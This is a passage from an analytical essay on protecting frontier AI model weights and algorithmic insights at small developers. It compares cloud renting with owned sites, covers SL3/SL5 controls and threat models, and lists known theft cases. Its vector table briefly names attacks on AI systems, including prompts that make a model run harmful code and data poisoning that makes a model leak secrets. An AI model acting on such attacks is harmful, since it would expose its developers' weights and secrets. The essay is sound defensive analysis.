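The staff numbers are rough estimates for 100,000 accelerators. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays and illness are counted. A colocation customer might need 26 repair technicians (the earlier estimate for a cluster this size), ten people to watch for intrusions and 15 engineers for networks, storage and firmware. An owner might add ten guard posts and four posts for power and cooling, which would take another 70 people and bring the total to about 120. Other assumptions would give other totals, but this one is close to the lower press figure for permanent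 jobs at Abilene. A colocation customer could hire fewer technicians by paying the building's own staff to do repairs, but that would give outsiders access to its racks again.

A tenant still has plenty of security work. According to Open Security Architecture's *Cloud Computing Pattern*, the cloud company usually secures the infrastructure, while the customer secures its data, settings and programs and manages who can log in. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has guidance for both. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) make providers responsible for the controls in their own services, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover 18 areas in which a developer needs its own controls.

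### Where small developers train now

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, closely resembles the imaginary company of 50. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* put its staff at over 50 in August 2026, in offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In early 2025 it had about 20, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. SSI is also unusually secretive. JNS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and that the company discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn.

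SSI has nevertheless relied on large outside companies for its hardware. Until mid-2026 it mainly used Google's TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that SSI rented them from the cloud business of Alphabet, Google's parent and an SSI investor. In July, Nvidia agreed to invest and to give SSI access to its Vera Rubin systems. In Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), co-founder Daniel Levy says that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." SSI expects the deal to multiply its computing tenfold within a year, according to Dina.

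Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". The two companies will also use SSI's insights to develop Nvidia's future products. SSI had kept its methods from almost everyone, but it showed some of them to a supplier that also sells to its competitors. Perhaps only a few people at Nvidia saw anything important, but SSI's need for hardware and money still directly weakened its protection of its algorithmic insights.

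Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has larger hardware plans. In March 2026, it announced that it would deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). That is about the size of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The lab is a less certain example of a small team because it does not seem to publish its current headcount.

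Few start-ups could buy a site like that. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of a gigawatt of data center at $50 billion to $60 billion (The Daily Upside, *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*). Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025 and was in talks in September 2026 to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). SSI has raised about $8 billion in total. The Economist counted 29 new research laboratories founded over two years (cited in Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Together they had raised $23 billion, less than half the price of one gigawatt.

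A single frontier run needs much less than a gigawatt, but even then buying costs far more than renting. The fifth of New Carlisle that the example run would occupy cost roughly $7 billion to build, whereas Epoch's estimate for a run of this size, Grok 4's, is $490 million. A company with SSI's funding could pay for several such runs, or spend nearly all its money on a building and chips and have little left for research. (The comparison flatters renting somewhat, because a developer also needs machines for its experiments for the rest of the year.)

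So these companies mostly rent, and several of them rent from Google. Under a contract that Google Cloud (2026) announced in April, Thinking Machines uses Google's machines, its storage, its software for assigning jobs to machines and a service that repairs faults automatically. Google's network also carries the weights between machines during reinforcement learning. A founding researcher at the laboratory said these services let the team concentrate on the work unique to it. This arrangement lets a small team run a big computer without growing, but it also puts Google's employees in charge of most of the systems around the weights. The machines are Nvidia GB300s, which use the Grace processor, so the confidential computing procedure described earlier apparently would not work on them.

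Google has similar customers in Mirendil and Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by the AI researcher David Silver (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Mirendil will use Google's cloud for all phases of training, according to *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research* (Tarre, 2026). Google also trains frontier models, so all these companies keep their work in a competitor's buildings. A specialized GPU cloud that trains no frontier models has less reason to want a tenant's weights.

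### Inherited defenses

A tenant is exposed to the provider's technicians but also gets the provider's defenses. Google, for example, designs much of its own server hardware and firmware, guards its sites day and night, and employs large teams to look for flaws. It also learns from attacks on its other customers. A company of 50 could not copy this in any reasonable time. If it tried, it could easily make the same mistake as the GPU rental companies that put baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on the public internet with their factory passwords.

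A developer can become safer by renting, even if thousands of outsiders gain potential access to its weights. Suppose a small team running its own machines has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights to hackers. Renting from a large cloud provider cuts that to 1%, but the provider's staff and suppliers add a risk of 0.5%, so the total falls to about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but I think renting does lower the total risk from amateurs and ordinary criminals, who are much more likely to find an unpatched server than to recruit a technician at Google.

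But the tenant has to guess the 0.5%, because it cannot watch the provider's cameras or interview its administrators. It relies mainly on audit reports, which may not cover the right things. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of the most widely used standards, concludes that the people who drafted them did not have AI training in mind. Many of the standards assume that an operator can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between the machines inside, too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. FAI also finds that the standards give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints. It studied sites with one owner and one tenant, but cloud companies use many of the same standards, so a provider can pass its audits and still protect a training run badly.

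Customers don't always use the information cloud providers give them. GAO, the US government's audit office, examined eight cloud systems at federal agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. Most had a monitoring plan but did not always review what the provider sent them. A developer whose survival depends on one model has a stronger motive to read the reports, though it may have only one or two people with time to do so.

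A small frontier developer has some bargaining power because it is a large customer. Tarre reports that Google and Mirendil worked together to design and deploy Mirendil's systems. But accelerators are scarce, so a start-up that needs them quickly can't easily insist on unusual terms. Special terms can also weaken the security it hoped to get from the cloud provider. A large cloud is well defended partly because it runs the same tested system for everyone, and a custom cluster with its own locks, network and administrators loses some of that benefit. A specialized GPU cloud may be more willing to negotiate, since one frontier developer could supply much of its revenue, but its standard defenses may also be weaker.

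### Owning the site

A company that owns its data center doesn't have to trust a provider's executives, but its team is no longer small. By the estimates above, it would grow from 50 people to about 170 and have more guards than researchers.

If the developer owned the data center, about as many people would work near the machines, but they would count as team exposure instead of infrastructure exposure. The developer benefits from this change only if it supervises those people better than a specialist company would, and there is no particular reason to expect a team of AI researchers to be good at managing guards. It could hire one contractor for the guards and another for the cooling, but that would bring outsiders back into the building.

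The 120 new employees add less risk than 120 new researchers would, because most of them would never log in to a server and a careful owner would keep them off the research network. The riskier hires are the 25 or so engineers who run the network and firmware and watch for intrusions, since some of them need the same wide access as a cloud operator's administrators. A large provider can use one such team for many sites, but a developer with a single site has to recruit the whole team for itself.

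An owner also has to develop more of its own security controls. FAI found that laboratories and data center operators either treat a training site like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. Improvised tools add risk because far fewer people have looked for flaws in software that one company recently wrote than in software that thousands of companies use. The owner still buys chips from the same few vendors, and FAI notes that this leaves buyers with little leverage.

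### What SL3 would take

A small developer that wants to defend its model weights against organized criminals and insiders can work from RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). It proposes 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalogue that many organizations already follow, to address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could put them in place gradually over six to 12 months.

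The list of controls is the same length for a company of any size. If each control takes one person two weeks to set up and document, the whole list takes about 11 person-years. That is about a fifth of a 50-person company's work for a year, or 0.2% of a 5,000-person company's. The real average could be well above or below two weeks. A tenant would have less to do, because its provider handles many of the physical and hardware controls. If the provider covered half the list, five or six people could finish the rest in a year, which a company with SSI's money could afford. Renting therefore makes SL3 easier to reach, provided that the developer can confirm that the provider has done its share.

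### What SL5 would take

Stopping the most capable states requires a different kind of data center. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the systems that use the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and its outgoing connection must be too slow for anyone to steal the model through it.

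The protected areas follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, pairs of interlocking doors, and shielding to block radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. Windows and wireless devices are banned. After an alarm, guards must arrive within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or 15 if it is locked away. A cluster cannot be locked away during a training run, so the five-minute limit presumably applies, and the guards would have to be on site. Keeping one four-person response team on duty at all hours takes about 20 employees.

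These rules also apply to the researchers' offices. A room with access to the protected network has to meet the same construction standard wherever it is, so SSI would need one in Palo Alto and another in Tel Aviv. Researchers would have to submit each program for testing and a digital signature before it ran on machines that hold the weights, so they could not write and test code interactively there. They could still experiment more freely elsewhere on the network. A team of 50 has fewer people to retrain, but many small teams work quickly because anyone can log in and fix a problem, which these rules would prevent.

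An ordinary cloud contract doesn't fit this design, because the provider's administrators normally manage the machines from outside. A provider could build a separate, disconnected site for one customer and staff it with people who pass the vetting. The developer would then pay for most of what an owner pays for and still depend on the provider's management.

The single-facility rule also makes training across several sites very difficult. Any transfer too big for an enclave's slow outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted disks. A truck can easily carry a full gradient for DeepSeek-V3, which is 1.3 terabytes, but disks can't be delivered every few seconds. A run that updates its weights every 10 seconds makes 8,640 updates a day, so sites that exchanged disks daily would each train alone for thousands of updates between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues offer daily exchanges as a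 speculative option for reinforcement learning and accept that multi-site training may prove infeasible. They list as an open question whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, and they might relax the rule if somebody showed that they can.

For now, a developer can avoid the problem by training at one large site. But only a handful of campuses are big enough for the largest runs, and other companies already use most of them, so the developer has few landlords to choose from.

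Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The task force behind the draft wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough only if the buildings and chips are ready, and both take years, so a start-up that suddenly trains a very valuable model could not buy this protection afterward.

### Secure sites for finished models

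Protecting a finished model is much easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that RAND thinks a builder could make today with proven technology. They divide the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most sensitive components behave as intended. RAND recommends these sites for national security work, emergency response and trials, but acknowledges that their fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access rule out many other uses.

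Training is one of the uses they suit badly. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a data center designed with similar choices to withstand attacks by a state. It has no networking, fixed software, very few people on site and users who can wait for their results. A training cluster needs nearly the opposite, because researchers keep changing the code, tens of thousands of chips exchange data constantly, and technicians have to replace broken parts every day. Once trained, however, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 can run on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer accelerators.

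A small team could still send its finished model to such a site and delete the other copies, which would shorten the time the weights spend in a less secure place. But this would not help if someone had already stolen a late checkpoint, and the team would have to bring the weights back to a training cluster whenever it wanted to improve the model.

### Fixed costs and who could share them

A small headcount reduces only some security costs. The cost of vetting, monitoring and secure laptops depends on how many people a company employs, while the cost of repair escorts, delivery inspections and shielded racks depends on how much hardware it uses. Other costs barely depend on either. Even a company with ten employees needs someone to design the site, staff the alarm room, run the system that approves code and work through RAND's 262 controls.

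Suppose these fixed costs come to $100 million a year. That is $2 million per employee for a company of 50 and $20,000 for a company of 5,000. A small frontier developer can probably still afford it, because $100 million would add only 2% to the computing bill of a developer that spends $490 million on a final run and ten times that on research computing in total. It will have more trouble recruiting the specialists and finding managers for a security department larger than its research team.

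Several small developers could divide these costs by sharing a site. Five tenants would each pay $20 million instead of $100 million, and one group of guards and security engineers could serve them all. Cloud companies already spread the cost of ordinary security across customers this way. At SL5, each tenant would need its own enclave and keys, and a separate hall if possible, so that a spy inside one company could not easily reach the other four. Even so, a site holding five valuable models would be worth a much more expensive attack, and its operators would be well placed to steal any of them.

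A government could pay for part of this and do some things that companies can't. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States and its companies have the option of SL5 if they need it. A government could also help with vetting, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. IAPS suggests that US agencies share intelligence with AI companies, collect reports of security incidents and map data center supply chains, none of which would require the government to run a building. The supply chain mapping would especially help a company of 50, which has nobody to send to the factories.

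A government-run site has a disadvantage for a developer that does not want to give its model to the government. Officials would control the guards, the building and perhaps the machines, just as a provider's executives do now, and they might also have legal powers to demand the weights. Foreign staff could also have trouble getting access. SSI has an office in Tel Aviv and Ineffable Intelligence is based in London, so a US facility that admitted only Americans would exclude some of SSI's staff and perhaps most of Ineffable's.

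## How much security a small team still gains

The objection's fourth premise is that most of the exposure remains when the team shrinks. One way to test this is to ask which of the 38 attack vectors (ways of stealing weights) listed by RAND a company of 50 would mostly escape. RAND grouped them by technique, not by how they depend on a company's size, so the sorting below is not RAND's, and its experts might well disagree with parts of it.

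### Which attacks shrink with the team

Attack vectors can be sorted by what would happen if a developer kept the same cluster but cut its staff from 5,000 to 50. If the cut would remove most of the openings for an attack, that vector depends on team size. If it would remove few or none, because the openings are in machines, buildings, software or suppliers that the developer still needs, the vector depends on the infrastructure. If it would remove many openings but also leave many, the vector depends on both. Five of the 38 vectors depend on something else.

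| Group | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink with the team | 7 | Tricking employees (social engineering); cracking passwords; using carelessly exposed passwords and keys; getting at employees' devices outside the office; bribery; extortion; placing a spy among job candidates |
| Follow the infrastructure | 14 | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; code flaws in access controls; stolen secrets that undermine a whole protocol; flaws in machine learning software and hardware; tampering with the machine learning supply chain; side channels (leaks through power use, sound or radio signals); direct access to sensitive machines; defeating locks and cameras; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-ins; military takeover; compromised services and equipment; compromised outside code |
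| Both | 12 | Flaws with a patch that nobody installed; known flaws without a full patch; single zero-days (flaws the vendor doesn't know about); zero-days in large numbers; spreading from one account to others; configuration mistakes; extra copies of the weights; weaker backup logins; reaching networks that are cut off from the internet; eavesdropping and wiretaps; planted USB sticks and similar devices; vendors with access to information |
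| Neither | 5 | Prompts that make a model run harmful code; reconstructing weights from a model's answers; training an imitation on those answers; pressure on the whole organization; access that the organization itself approves |

The risk from extra copies of the weights, for example, depends only partly on team size. Researchers in a small team make and forget fewer temporary copies, but the cluster saves checkpoints regardless of how many researchers there are. The first three vectors in the last row depend on who can use the model, so a developer that trains a model without selling access mostly avoids them. The other two depend on who has power over the company, and a government can probably pressure a company of 50 as easily as one of 5,000.

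The first row is the most disputable, because a thief can also trick, bribe or blackmail the provider's staff. Even if the thief can target everyone who works at a site like Abilene, the cut reduces the number of targets by 97% if the site has 100 permanent workers and by 74% if it has 1,700, which is why these vectors are in the first row. But someone who thinks that one of the provider's administrators is worth dozens of researchers to a thief would move all seven vectors to "both", leaving the first row empty. Habryka and Karnofsky's disagreement about Anthropic's cloud providers was largely about the same thing.

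The placement of some vectors in the second row is also debatable. "Services and equipment" covers office printers and chat software as well as GPUs. A company of 5,000 buys many more printers than a company of 50, but not many more kinds, and a flaw in one kind affects every printer of that kind. Side channels would belong under "both" if they often started with employees. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers used a phone's microphone to work out passwords from the sound of typing.

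The second row is twice as long as the first, but that doesn't mean infrastructure carries twice the risk, because the vectors aren't equally feasible. Military takeover and social engineering each count as one vector, although very few attackers could carry out a military takeover, while RAND mentions a phishing service that gets around multifactor authentication for $400 a month. RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack was for each type of attacker, but the imagined victim was an average technology company with basic security, so a frontier developer can't simply add up the scores. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, the categories that matter most to the objection.

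Real thefts also combine several vectors. In one of RAND's examples, hackers attacked the password manager company LastPass by exploiting a media program on an employee's home computer, using a flaw that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. They then recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company data. In another example, hackers broke into the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. A smaller staff would have given the LastPass hackers fewer home computers to try, but Target would have needed heating regardless of its staff size.

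### Two ways to combine the risks

Let T be the chance that someone steals the weights through the team in a given year, and F the chance that someone steals them through the infrastructure. Suppose shrinking the team lowers T from 20% to 1%. The percentages in this example are illustrative.

T falls by less than headcount does. If 5,000 employees create a 20% risk and each adds the same independent risk, 50 employees would create a risk of about 0.2%. A 1% risk would mean that each person at the small company is between four and five times as risky. This seems reasonable, because people in small teams tend to have wider access and fewer security staff monitoring them.

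If the two routes are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is (1 − T)(1 − F), so the total risk is:

total = 1 − (1 − T)(1 − F)

Shrinking the team lowers the total from 28% to about 11% if F is 10%, and from 44% to about 31% if F is 30%. The total can't fall below F, even if the company has no employees.

The other model assumes that the attacker chooses the easier of the two routes. The total is then the larger of T and F. With F at 10%, shrinking the team lowers the total from 20% to 10%. With F at 30%, the total stays at 30%, because the attacker was already going through the data center.

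In the second model, shrinking the company also stops improving security quite early. With F at 10%, the developer gets the whole benefit once T has fallen to 10%. If every employee adds the same risk, that happens at about 2,400 people, so a company of 50 is no safer than one of 2,400.

Whether "most" of the exposure remains therefore depends on how F compares with the large company's T. In this example, more than half of the original risk remains if F is above about 15% in the first model or 10% in the second. The fourth premise holds only if the infrastructure is at least half as dangerous as a team of 5,000.

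### Which model fits which attacker

The independent model suits a company with many unrelated enemies, because each route has its own attackers and both risks count. A criminal who sends fake login pages to thousands of companies doesn't consider whether bribing a technician in Texas would be easier. A disgruntled administrator at the cloud provider is a threat however well the researchers guard their laptops.

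A single attacker with a limited budget is closer to the second model. An industrial espionage group (OC3 on RAND's scale) would probably study the developer, then commit to whichever attack looked easiest.

The most capable states can try both routes in a top-priority operation, so the independent model applies again, with much higher numbers. If F is 80% and shrinking the team lowers T from 60% to 10%, the total falls only from 92% to 82%. Against this attacker, the strong reading of the objection is close to right, unless the developer can greatly reduce F.

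Neither model is quite realistic. Attackers who find a small team too difficult may turn to its data center, which would raise F, so the independent model probably overstates the benefit of shrinking. But some thefts require access through both the team and the data center. If a thief needs both a stolen employee account (a 20% chance) and a helper in the data center (30%), the chance of getting both is 6%. Lowering the chance of stealing an account to 1% lowers the combined chance to 0.3%. A small team helps most when the developer's security prevents anyone from stealing the weights through either one alone.

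### If infrastructure is riskier for a small company

The calculations so far give both companies the same F. A small company's could be higher, because it has fewer people to check its provider's work and more difficulty paying the fixed costs of security. It could also be lower if the company trains on one campus while a large laboratory spreads its models across many providers. In this table, T still falls from 20% to 1%, and each arrow goes from the large company to the small one:

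| F | Total if the routes are independent | Total if the attacker takes the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 10% | 28% → 11% | 20% → 10% |
| 30% → 30% | 44% → 31% | 30% → 30% |
| 10% → 20% | 28% → 21% | 20% → 20% |
| 10% → 30% | 28% → 31% | 20% → 30% |
| 30% → 10% | 44% → 11% | 30% → 10% |

If the large company, with 5,000 employees, has an F of 10%, the small company loses its whole advantage once its own F reaches about 27% in the first model or 20% in the second. Above that, the small company is easier to steal from than the large one. A start-up that rents machines from a careless provider could plausibly be in this position.

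Once a team is small, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the infrastructure. With T at 1% and F at 10%, eliminating the team's risk would lower the total by less than one percentage point. Halving F, perhaps with confidential computing, would lower it by about five. A 50-person company worried about theft should therefore probably spend any additional security money on its data center rather than on watching its researchers more closely.

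### Weights and algorithmic insights

Because algorithmic insights can leak in conversation, T is larger relative to F for insights than for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them, including six that they added specifically for insights:

- former employees
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- reading over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the office
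- surveillance from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows

By the same rule, the first three threats shrink with the team. Surveillance shrinks in part, since a small company has fewer rooms to bug but still has some. Only poisoned data has little to do with headcount.

The 20 experts consulted were most worried about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted employees and casual conversations that reveal too much. They thought even amateurs could use former employees, exposed passwords and social engineering, because these attacks rely on the victim's mistakes and require little skill. A company with fewer people should make fewer such mistakes.

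Suppose shrinking the team lowers T for insights from 40% to 4%, while F is only 5%. If the routes are independent, the total falls from 43% to 9%, or by about four fifths. For weights, the same formula gave a reduction of about three fifths with F at 10%, and less than a third with F at 30%.

The best counterargument is that a large company can divide its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central defense for insights is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need. As with access to weights, a company of 5,000 that shares a secret with only a few dozen people may be safer than a company of 50 where everyone knows it. Small teams are hard to divide because their members often work on several things at once. At the highest security level, nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Even large companies would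 find this rule difficult to follow, since researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

A small company's leaks would therefore be rarer but worse. Suppose a typical leaker at the small company reveals 80% of its secrets, while one at a well-divided large company reveals 5%. Each leak at the small company then reveals 16 times as large a share. If the small company has only a hundredth as many leaks, it loses about a sixth as much overall, but a single leak can still expose most of its secrets.

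Some of the recommended precautions also assume a larger staff. One measure against state hackers requires employees to take vacations and rotate their duties, so that whoever covers for them may notice something wrong. A team with one specialist in each area may have nobody to cover. The same security level bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, which could be a serious problem for a company that stays small by having AI do much of its programming. Internal assistants are also a risk, because one with broad access to a company's code can show restricted information to people who shouldn't see it.

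Infrastructure security still matters for protecting insights, because a thief can learn some of them from stolen weights and the training code has to run on the provider's machines. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips and engineers to apply an insight. An ordinary criminal would have to find a buyer for the insight, but a rival developer could use it in several generations of its own models, and so might well prefer it to the weights.

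### What known cases show

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by an employee, Google software engineer Linwei Ding. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account over about a year from May 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). The files covered Google's TPU and GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. They contained know-how rather than model weights. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China to build similar systems. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company claimed experience with Google's platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

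In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. It was the Justice Department's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

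The case at OpenAI is still only an accusation. On September 30, 2026, the company found an audio recorder plugged into a conference room television. The Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations there. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that the engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6.

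A smaller team might not have prevented what prosecutors describe. In a company of 50, colleagues would be more likely to notice an engineer hanging around a room where he had no business. But he might also have been invited to the meetings and heard what was said without a recorder.

Small companies also allege leaks by insiders. The Independent's *AI device startup that sued OpenAI and Jony Ive is now suing* covers a 2025 lawsuit in which iyO, a start-up that makes an AI earpiece, accused a former executive of leaking a drawing of an unreleased product. iyO doesn't train frontier models, so its case is only weak evidence about the security of model weights at companies that do.

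Two known leaks involved the weights of leading models. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved outside researchers. In 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for leaking one of the company's models, which RAND calls only "arguably" one of the most capable of its time. Neither leak required a dishonest employee at the developer or a break-in at a data center.

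Adding the two Anthropic incidents described earlier gives this list:

| Victim | Where it began | What the person took or sought | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Employee | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Seven trade-secret convictions stand, seven espionage convictions overturned; appeal pending |
| OpenAI | Employee (alleged) | Private conversations | Criminal charge; plea of not guilty |
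| iyO | Former executive (alleged) | Product drawing | Civil suit filed in 2025 |
| Meta | Outsider with approved access | Model weights | No known prosecution |
| Mistral | Customer's employee | Model weights | No known prosecution |
| Anthropic | Contractors at data-labeling companies | Use of an unreleased model | Disclosed by Anthropic; no known prosecution |
| Anthropic | Users of its models (alleged) | Answers for training a rival model | Public accusation against MiniMax |

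Three of the seven cases began with a current or former employee, and none began in a data center. This is only weak evidence that small teams are safer, because the sample is tiny, incomplete and biased. Companies and prosecutors can only report what they discover. RAND notes that most advanced hacking operations go on for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

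Employees are also easier to catch and prosecute than foreign intelligence officers. They leave records on company systems, appear on company cameras and usually live in a country where the police can arrest them. Suppose employees committed ten thefts and another ten happened through data centers, and that half of the employee thefts became public but only one in 20 of the data center thefts did. The public would hear of about five employee thefts and probably at most one through a data center. That would look much like the real public record, even though the two routes were equally dangerous.

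A provider may not want to disclose that its own technician stole from a customer, and the customer may never find out. Suppliers are also hard to judge from outside. Mint relays a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies considered an executive at one of Nvidia's customers to be a Chinese intelligence asset, and that this executive had been in contact with Nvidia's then chief executive. Nvidia says those contacts were not unusual and such customers receive no sensitive trade secrets. Nobody has publicly shown that a theft took place, so the episode isn't in the table.

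The size of the victims also distorts the record. Google and OpenAI employ far more people than a company like SSI, so they would have more dishonest employees even if their employees were just as trustworthy. They also have more people looking for spies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have all advertised counterintelligence jobs in the last couple of years, mostly at salaries of $200,000 to $500,000, according to The Straits Times. A company of 50 may have nobody in such a job, so a recorder hidden behind its television could go unnoticed for a long time.
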